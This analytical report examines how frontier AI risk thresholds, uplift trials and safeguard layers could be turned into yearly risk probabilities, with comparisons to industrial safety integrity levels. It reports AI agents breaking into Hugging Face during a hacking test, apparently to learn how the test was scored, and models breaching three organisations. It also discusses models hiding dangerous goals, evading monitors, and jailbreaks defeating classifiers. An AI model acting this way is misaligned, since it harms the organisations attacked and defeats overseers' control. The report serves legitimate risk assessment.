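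The three largest developers word their thresholds similarly but have reached different verdicts. Anthropic has provisionally treated its lower threshold as crossed since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. An outsider can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro was less capable or Google DeepMind set a higher bar.

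Anthropic has had trouble applying its own wording. In April 2026 it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. It also wrote that, taken literally, the upper threshold, which covers help to expert teams with novel weapons, is one that "many models already" meet. That reading did not match the risk the company had in mind, and Anthropic revised the upper threshold in May. Anyone who had based a probability on the literal text would have assigned an extreme risk to models that the company considered far less dangerous.

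### Uplift in written plans

Uplift trials could quantify "significant" uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control group and made far fewer critical errors. Each group had eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). It listed no such trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or four other developers.

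Anthropic's published ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a test of experts, so they bear on its upper threshold and not on help to novices. According to the Opus 4.5 system card, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and assessors scored the text. The ratio compares the scores of participants who used the model with those of their control group, and it was 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had said in advance that it would treat either a ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, as an important signal. Users of Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures.

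The near miss depends heavily on the control groups. Everyone in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, so its control group did better. Dividing the published scores by the published ratios gives control averages of about 0.34 for the Opus 4.5 trial and 0.27 for the Opus 4 trial. Against the earlier control group, Opus 4.5 would have had a ratio of 2.4. That comparison would be unfair because its users had twice as long, but a fixed threshold of 2 means little when control scores vary this much. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. Anterola and colleagues think that the rise from 1.82 to 1.97 could be noise, as could the slight decline in helpfulness Anthropic reported for the next model, Opus 4.6.

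The formula also needs a ratio of success probabilities, not a ratio of scores. Anthropic says that even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. Participants who had Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures, so they may have produced hardly any workable protocols, and the control group may have produced none. The score nearly doubled, but the chance of success could have stayed close to zero or increased many times over from almost zero.

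A later result may have passed one of the signals. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that participants who used the model averaged 4.3 critical failures. If the summary is correct and the scoring had not changed, that average is below the 4.5 line. Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the upper threshold.

### Uplift in a laboratory

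Written plans leave out the manual skill that laboratory work requires. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory procedures, and it saw no uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

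Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting novices' chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling more than half the time.

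The results showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The AI models often gave wrong answers in one of the core tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

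This is the best available measurement for the middle term of the formula, because the researchers counted successes instead of scoring text. But it covers only laboratory work, and doesn't measure who would attempt an attack or what would happen afterwards.

### From skill to a yearly probability

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) converts a capability threshold into a yearly probability. It covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, defined the threshold by the results of two experiments. In one, AI would enable an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the other, an expert panel would rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

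His model has six factors. It starts with the number of people at each level of education, the share who have the skill, and the share the authorities would stop. It then multiplies by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table shows central figures before any safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets.

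| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti defined his threshold as an experimental result, so it can be compared with the laboratory trial. The trial's counts are compatible with anything from AI lowering novices' success rate by about ten percentage points to AI raising it by about seven. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of the threshold's ten-point increase, if the trial's tasks are a fair substitute for making an influenza virus and eight weeks is long enough.

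Only the number of people with degrees comes from a count. Righetti estimated the other factors by judgment, drawing on case studies, comparisons with other kinds of event, a forecasting survey and interviews. For example, he assumed that about 0.03 in a million science graduates with the necessary skill would try to make a virus each year, and that AI would double this to 0.06. This assumed increase doubles the group's contribution to the risk, and no trial of laboratory skill could confirm it.

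The deaths in the table also cannot be added to expected harms from other sources, because expected harms are means and these figures are medians of a very lopsided distribution. If Righetti's uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities like this, the mean is about four times the median in both columns. The expected toll would then rise from roughly 8,000 deaths a year to 58,000, an increase of 50,000 instead of 12,000.

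Righetti estimates an average increase of 12,000 deaths a year, values it at about $100 billion, and suggests that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition concerns the size of an event, not a yearly average. An epidemic in his calculation kills about 2.5 million people, which would meet the definition with or without AI. The AI model makes such an epidemic more likely, and OpenAI has set no limit on that likelihood.

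The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a larger survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters directly for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

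The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards, but in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median yearly risk in that scenario was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if developers prevented jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 1.5% and the 0.4% but not the 1.25%, so readers could easily mistake them for the start and end of one reduction.

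Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Read literally, the survey then implies a yearly risk of 1.5%. However, forecasters who imagine a model passing the test by early 2026 may also imagine faster AI progress in general, or assume that such a model would be of real help with lab work. The laboratory trial casts doubt on the second assumption. The 1.5% is the risk experts estimated for the world they pictured on hearing that a model had passed, and the test result may account for only part of the increase.

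In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. The median forecaster expected 27% of the participants with AI to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual rate. The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, and it was 0.2% among the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results.

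The panel also estimated how much greater laboratory success would raise the risk. If a future trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median probability would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the success rate would thus a little more than double the estimated risk. One possible reason is that "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, which chatbots for novices would hardly affect. The 0.3% also can't serve as a baseline for terrorism, because nobody asked the panel how much of it was due to accidents.

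### Why there is no biological floor

Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum threshold for cybersecurity but decided against one for biology. No available biology test meets all three of their conditions: models can still improve on it, several groups have validated it, and it covers the whole attack. Leading models score about 52% on the virologists' test and experts about 22%, but the test covers only one part of the process. Anthropic's expert trials come closer to covering the whole process, but nobody outside the company can repeat them. Experts have also not published stage-by-stage estimates that developers across the industry accept.

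They divide an attack into six stages. A would-be attacker mainly lacks information at some stages and materials or practical skill at others. Every stage has to succeed, so they argue that AI's help with information may not raise the overall chance of success much while the practical stages remain difficult.

This argument depends on how much room for improvement each stage has. When probabilities are multiplied, doubling one doubles the result, however small the others are. But AI help with a stage that novices already get through half the time can at most double the overall chance, while help with a stage they get through once in 1,000 attempts could raise it as much as a thousandfold. Anterola and colleagues therefore want measurements of the practical stages, and warn that laboratory automation is already making some of them easier. They also point out that some stages have alternative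 routes. An attacker who can try two independent routes, each with a 10% chance, gets through the stage 19% of the time, so treating it as a single route would understate the risk.

They do outline a future floor. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the overall uplift exceeded a set ratio, such as Anthropic's 2, and the uplift was concentrated in the practical stages.

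The choice of 2 needs more thought, because Anthropic set that number for experts' scores on written work, while this floor concerns novices' chances of success. Using the 90th percentile also means that uncertainty alone can trigger the floor. For example, the floor would apply if experts' best guess was that AI made no difference but their 90% range was wider than about 0.4 to 2.4. That may be a sensible precaution, but it means a model above the floor could be either dangerous or poorly understood. The same ambiguity makes today's precautionary decisions hard to convert into probabilities.

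Once a company treats a threshold as crossed, it also has less reason to keep measuring the capability. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already assumes that Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with basic training, so its assessment focuses on experts. The reviewers ask for new tests developed with third parties, larger human trials and independent risk assessments. A new trial with novices might not change Anthropic's obligations, but anyone estimating the risk would still need to know whether the uplift was 1.4 or 14.

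### Loss of control

Loss of control means, roughly, that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they fail to stop it. As with a deliberate epidemic, there is no past frequency on which to base an estimate of such a catastrophe. Biologists broadly agree on the steps needed to make a biological weapon, so an estimator can ask them about each one, but there is no accepted sequence of steps from a misaligned model to a catastrophe. Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk divides the problem using three kinds of misalignment, but other researchers could divide it differently.

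Anthropic has mostly argued its case in words. In their pilot report on sabotage, Bowman and colleagues rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not fully negligible", mainly because they were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being detected.

To convert such an argument into a probability, an assessor needs to know how its parts might fail together. Suppose the assessor gives a 10% chance that the model has dangerous goals, a 10% chance that it can carry out sabotage and a 10% chance that monitoring misses it. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.1%. But a model that was good at concealment might pass the tests for dangerous goals, look less capable than it was and also evade monitoring. In the extreme case where one fact makes all three true, the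 chance is 10%, even though the assessor's three estimates are the same.

Anthropic sometimes assesses a newer model's risk by comparing it with an older model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing "very low alignment risk", and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. The inference is reasonable, but it makes the estimate for Opus 5 depend on the one for Fable 5. If the tests missed something in Fable 5, they probably missed it in Opus 5 too, so the two assessments are not fully independent evidence.

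Anthropic also used judgement to decide whether it had to make a full argument about misalignment. Its earlier policy required one for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic could easily rule this out for models that scored below certain limits on its tests. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 roughly reached those limits, scoring 0.604 on one set of research tasks where the limit was 0.6. The company then relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude for coding. Half reported that their productivity had at least doubled, but none thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold.

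### The break-ins disclosed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

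Six days earlier, the Opus 5 system card had repeated the "very low" assessment of Fable 5. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, citing its incidents, so evidence did change the rating, but nobody can say whether it changed enough. "Very low" did not imply any particular number of break-ins, so the four that occurred could not contradict it.

A break-in is a precursor, an event that might come before a catastrophe but usually won't. In principle, one can estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophe by multiplying the number of precursors per year by the chance that any one of them escalates. The four break-ins give a rough minimum for the number of precursors, since developers may not have noticed others, but they give almost no information about the chance of escalation. At four incidents a year, the yearly risk would be about 4% if one in 100 escalated, and 0.0004% if one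 in a million did.

The incidents can still shift a risk estimate by changing how likely it is that controls are weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor gives a 90% chance that controls are sound, with a catastrophic risk of 0.01% a year, and a 10% chance that they are weak, with a risk of 1% a year. The combined risk is about 0.11%. If a break-in is ten times as likely in a given year under weak controls, seeing one raises the chance of weak controls to 53% and the combined risk to about 0.53%, nearly five times the earlier figure. The increase would be slight if the two cases differed only a little.

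These incidents also happened during hacking tests, in which developers ask models to carry out attacks and may have switched off some safeguards. Break-ins could be rarer in ordinary use. But companies test models all the time, so a total of the risk to society has to include the risk from testing. A developer could make its ratings easier to check by publishing how many incidents of this kind it expects in the coming year. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with the actual number, without waiting for a catastrophe to show whether the rating was wrong.

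### Five times faster than trend

Automated AI research is even harder to convert into a risk probability, because it does harm only by making other dangers arrive sooner. Anterola and colleagues consider it unfeasible for now to model the resulting harm and propose a limit on the speed of progress instead. An AI model would cross their threshold if AI progress ran at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

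OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds can be compared using the companies' own wording. OpenAI's is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, which is taken to last a year for this comparison. Doubling the usual rate for 12 months yields 12 extra months of progress. Progress at five times the usual rate yields four extra months of progress each month, or 12 over three months. The two thresholds therefore match if "several months" means three and both companies use the same trend. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which is compatible with either threshold.

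The speed of AI progress can be measured by how fast scores rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At five times the earlier rate, Mythos Preview would have scored about 175.

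A rate of 2.7 is already above the doubling in Anthropic's standard, although Anterola and colleagues measured it over four and a half months rather than a year. Anthropic also requires that research automation plausibly explain much of the increase, and the index can't distinguish the effect of automation from that of extra computing power or more staff.

A company could also stay below the limit by delaying a release. If a model scored 175 after 134 days but its developer held it back for another two months, the measured speed would fall from five times the trend to about three and a half. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the date a model became available internally, but companies don't always publish that date. They also acknowledge that the measure is backward-looking. Anthropic's speed in producing Mythos Preview reflects the help its researchers had from earlier models,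 and the effect of Mythos Preview itself would appear only in how quickly its successors are produced.

The 2.7 is a ratio of two speeds. It isn't tied to an event, a number of victims or a probability, so adding it to a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic would be meaningless. A speed of five times the trend could lead to disaster or to a year's worth of medical discoveries arriving early.

An estimator could still account for faster progress by adjusting the other estimates. Suppose the yearly risk from biological misuse is 0.2% with today's models and would double with each year of progress at the usual rate. Twelve extra months of progress would then raise this year's risk to 0.4%. The additional 0.2 percentage points belong in the biological estimate, not in a separate entry for automated research. The estimator would also need to know how quickly each risk grows as models improve, which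 the trials and surveys in biology do not show.

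## From a safety level to the risk that remains

Righetti's figures for an epidemic and the $67.9 billion estimate for cybercrime both apply to a model without effective safeguards. To turn either into residual risk, an estimator needs to know how much of the harm the safeguards prevent when a real attacker tests them, or when the model itself misbehaves. A safety level lists the safeguards but doesn't supply that number.

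Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described what its measures should achieve, but only in words. ASL-2 security meant a system that could "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". Systems that stop 55% and 99% of such attackers both stop most of them, but the first lets through 45 times as many.

Two models "at ASL-3" could also have different protections. A model above the lower biological threshold needed both the ASL-3 security measures and the ASL-3 measures against misuse. A model above only the lower threshold for automated research needed the security measures and a written case about misalignment, but not the measures against misuse.

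### The share that gets through

The basic calculation is short:

residual risk = unmitigated risk × share of the harm that gets through

Here the unmitigated risk is only the risk the model adds, because a developer's safeguards can't reduce the danger from people who never use the model. Suppose a model without safeguards would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.2% to 1.0%, and safeguards remove 90% of the added risk. The model then adds 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.8, and the total chance is 0.28%.

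The remaining risk has to be measured as a share of harm, which can differ greatly from the share of requests or people that a safeguard lets through. Blocked users can rephrase and try again, and the people who persist may be the most dangerous. Suppose 95 of every 100 attackers are amateurs who would cause 40% of the harm, and the other five are experts who would cause 60%. If a safeguard stopped every amateur and no experts, only 5% of attackers would get through, but 60% of the harm would remain.

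Developers use several layers of safeguards, such as customer checks, classifiers and monitoring. Multiplying the shares of attackers who get past each layer understates the share who get past all of them if some attackers can defeat any layer. Suppose two layers each let through 10% of attackers. If the layers fail independently, 1% get past both. Now suppose 5% of attackers are experts who can defeat any layer, and the rest have an independent 5% chance of getting past each one. Each layer still lets through about 10%, but 5.2% get past both. Adding a third such layer would reduce the share who get past every layer to 0.1% in the first case, but only to 5.0% in the second.

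In a common-cause failure, one fault makes several safeguards fail together. The theft of a model's weights is an extreme case because it bypasses every safeguard at once. According to the University of Edinburgh's lecture *ISO 61508 Development* (2024), designers should also consider whether a safeguard's failure shares a cause with the event it guards against. This seems especially relevant to loss of control. A more capable model could do more damage and also be better at evading its monitors, so both the unmitigated risk and the share of it that safeguards fail to stop would rise.

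### Getting below $1 billion a year

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues express the share as an exposure factor. This is the harm under a given form of access, divided by the harm if anyone could use the model through a public interface. The factor can exceed 1 because people with a model's weights can copy it, retrain it and remove its protections. The table gives their estimates for Mythos Preview.

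| Form of access | Added harm a year | Compared with public access |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | 200% |
| Public interface | $67.9 billion | 100% |
| Public interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion | 58% |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | 0.5% |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | close to 0% |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). A limit of $500 million would require about 0.74%. These targets depend on the estimated cost of cybercrime without AI. As that estimate rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the two ends of its confidence interval, the target for a $1 billion limit falls from about 7% to 0.7%.

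Restricting access to vetted customers appears to meet the target easily, but the factors behind that result are Anterola and colleagues' own assumptions. They build each factor from five parts:

exposure = access × ability × volume × missed detection + leakage

The first four factors are the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability is still available to them, how heavily they can use it, and the chance that monitoring misses them. Leakage covers routes such as theft. The assumption is that 1% of the least skilled attackers would pass the customer checks, compared with nearly all state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate users.

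The exposure factors for these two groups are 0.001 and 0.09. The monitoring and the limits on ability and volume must therefore remove about nine-tenths of the harm from attackers who get in, even those who work for a state. The multiplication also assumes that attackers who can fool the customer checks are no better than others at evading the monitoring.

The estimate for vetted customers is particularly sensitive to the exposure of criminals who attack large firms, which Anterola and colleagues set at 0.009. If it were 0.05, the total would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.05 billion and exceed the limit. Anterola and colleagues treat 1.5% as a target for auditors and don't claim that any existing access scheme meets it.

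The figure for internal use covers only misuse by insiders and by outsiders who break in or steal the model. It leaves out harm from a model acting on its own, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Restricting a model to employees could therefore remove nearly all the risk in the table and still leave most of the risk from misalignment.

### Which safeguard measurements exist

An auditor checking the 1.5% target would need several rates. Anterola and colleagues note that the evidence for these rates is scattered among standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports, and may not be public for every kind of attacker and access.

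| Measurement needed | What seems to be available |
|---|---|
| False identities that pass customer checks | Standards and laboratory tests for identity checks in general |
| Jailbreak attempts that succeed | Some results from developers and outside testers |
| Misuse that monitoring misses | Little public data |
| Customer accounts that criminals take over | Security reports, mostly on other online services |
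| Access bought through front companies or other customers | Little public data |
| Theft of weights, or misuse by insiders | No established yearly rate |

Jailbreaks have the most published results. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers had cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts in one of its tests from 86% to 4.4%. If harm fell in proportion, about 5% of it would remain, more than three times the cyber target. But the test counted attempts, not attackers or harm, and it did not cover cyberattacks. Soon afterwards, a few participants in a public challenge got past every stage. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some had become much harder to defeat.

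Safeguard versions can usefully be compared by how many hours a skilled tester needs to find a jailbreak. To convert those hours into a fraction of harm, an estimator would also have to know how many attackers have the skill and patience to work that long, and whether a successful attacker would share the method.

### Safety levels with failure rates

Engineers in other industries already use safety levels that include failure rates. IEC 61508 is an international standard for automatic protection systems, such as one that opens a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the most demanding.

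| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour, if in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

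Engineers can choose a level by working backwards from the tolerable risk. If a reactor would have a serious accident once every ten years without protection, and the operator can tolerate one every 5,000 years, the protection has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which requires SIL 2. AI developers can't do the same calculation from their frameworks because they haven't stated what risk they would tolerate.

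On this scale, cutting exposure to 1.5% reduces it by a factor of 68, which is within the SIL 1 band. The target for a $500 million limit is a reduction by a factor of about 135, which falls in SIL 2. So the reduction that Anterola and colleagues call for is modest by the standards of industrial safety. But attackers look for a classifier's weaknesses, a problem that doesn't arise when a reactor's relief valve sticks by accident.

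The numbers also mean less for software than the table suggests. Hardware wears out at rates engineers can measure, but software fails because of design mistakes that no one found beforehand. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) explains that IEC 61508 deliberately omits probabilities for such failures. According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), developers don't have to demonstrate that their software meets the failure rate for its level. The standard recommends development methods instead, and Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases where anyone has adequately demonstrated the rate.

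Bishop (2005) argues in *SILs and Software* that there is "no technical basis" for linking the recommended methods to the failure rates. He describes a real 200,000-line program written by a process that complied with SIL 1. Its developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. His worst-case formula implied a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so that interval was probably pessimistic. Even his most favourable figure, 14,000 hours, was well short of SIL 1, though other protections made the system as a whole safe enough.

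Bishop also points out that the same methods leave more faults in a larger program. A process that leaves three faults per thousand lines will leave three in a thousand-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program. Similarly, if a new model doubles the unmitigated risk and the same AI classifiers still let through 2% of the harm, the residual risk doubles at the same safety level.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes AI Safety Levels as a possible counterpart to SILs and suggests that equivalent standards for frontier AI could be worth developing, despite long-standing reservations about SILs. Bishop's example suggests how this could go wrong. If regulators assigned a failure band to ASL-3 and accepted the list of measures as proof, estimators would have a number to add but no evidence that it was correct.

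The labels would also need care, because the same letter can mean different failure rates in different industries. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reports that level D is the strictest for cars, at roughly one failure in 100 million hours, but the second loosest for aircraft software, at roughly one failure in 1,000 hours.

### Biosafety levels and the risk of escape

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels, which have no specified failure rates. The four biosafety levels specify practices, equipment and building features for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A laboratory qualifies for a level by having these protections and does not have to show how often infections escape.

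Scientists tried to supply that number after researchers altered bird-flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby used records from American laboratories at biosafety level 3 to estimate a rate of about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. They put the chance that such an infection would spread worldwide at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the infection rate by this chance gave a 0.01% to 0.1% probability of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did this work. Using the upper probability and a wide range of possible death tolls, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

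Ron Fouchier, whose group in Rotterdam had done some of the ferret research, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He objected that the American records came from work with other organisms under other conditions, and he factored in his own laboratory's additional precautions. He concluded that an infected worker would spread the virus to others less than once in 33 billion years. The two sides' estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, although both concern work at biosafety level 3.

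Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may not describe a particular one. But an estimate as low as his is credible only if the calculation is almost certainly correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this argument about very small risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose Fouchier's calculation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and that if it does, the true yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall yearly risk is then about 1 in 10 million, more than 3,000 times his figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he overlooked something, such as a way for several precautions to fail together.

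Estimates of the risk that remains at ASL-3 could vary just as widely. One assessor might start from how often similar safeguards have failed elsewhere, while another might multiply the claimed strengths of one company's layers of safeguards.

### What testing can establish

Testing a safeguard directly avoids some of this guesswork, but testers need many trials to establish a low failure rate. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/n. With no failures in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at that confidence level.

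| Claimed failure rate | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,600,000 |

By this rule, testers could support a 1.5% rate with about 200 failure-free trials, but a claim of one in a million would need three million. If the one-in-a-million claim covers a whole year in which 100 serious attackers try, each attempt can have only about a 1-in-100-million chance of succeeding, and supporting that would take 300 million failure-free trials.

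A trial here means one attacker's whole effort. A hired tester who sends 20,000 requests has not run 20,000 independent trials, because the requests probably rely on a few ideas. Testers also have to resemble the attackers the developer is worried about, and few companies could recruit 200 people with the skill and persistence of a criminal group.

Ladkin and Littlewood set two further conditions, that testers notice every failure and that the test inputs have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in use. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. Its operating record contains no failures because no ordinary user enters the combination of inputs that switches the mode on. If a new customer occasionally sends that combination, the software fails repeatedly despite its clean record. A jailbreak is also a rare input that makes protections fail, but attackers search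 for jailbreaks and share the ones they find.

In another example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. An AI developer could likewise be wrong about what its safeguards depend on. Failures are also harder to notice with AI misuse than with machinery, because a company may never learn that an answer it considered harmless helped someone build a weapon.

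Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered much stricter claims in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). For critical flight software, the target was less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testing this would take three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. They concluded that good development methods, backup versions, formal proofs and experience with similar systems each add some confidence, but not the several orders of magnitude needed to make up the difference. They also showed that, for someone who knows almost nothing else about it, a system that has run for some time without failure has only about an even chance of running for as long again.

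On that reasoning, six months without a known breach would justify little more than 50% confidence in another six months without one. AI developers usually have short records because they change models and safeguards every few months, and each substantial change makes the earlier trials less representative. Developers could therefore use tests to show that a safeguard stops most attackers, or perhaps 98% of them, but they would need more than tests to show that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a million.

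### Confidence in a safety case

Developers can combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a type of structured argument OpenAI has begun to write for its models. An estimator then needs to know how likely the argument is to be right. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate that probability for part of an argument that a model could not meaningfully help cyberattackers.

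The fragment had seven components, and the conclusion held only if all seven did. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each component needed about 99.3%, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Dividing the 5% doubt equally among the components gives nearly the same answer, about 0.7% each. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to justify when a component involves a judgement about the future. A full safety case would have many more components. With 70 independent components at 99.3% each, confidence in the whole would be about 61%.

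A claim can be stronger if several independent arguments support it. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. As with layers of safeguards, the benefit is smaller if both arguments depend on the same tests.

Even 95% confidence may not be enough when the unmitigated risk is large. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that restricting access to vetted customers keeps added cyber harm to $0.32 billion a year, and that the harm is the full $67.9 billion if the developer is wrong. The expected harm is then 0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 67.9, or about $3.7 billion a year. To get below $1 billion, the developer would need about 99% confidence, and if the argument had seven components, each would need almost 99.9%. This is a pessimistic case, since faulty safeguards may still stop some attackers, but the calculation should include both the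 claimed harm and the confidence in that claim.

For cars and aircraft, standards specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues know of no such standard for frontier AI, so each company decides when it has done enough safety work. They tried using language models in place of human experts to estimate the probabilities in a safety case, which makes the procedure easier to repeat. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, as SaferAI's team found when its simulated experts estimated much lower quantities than its human experts did.

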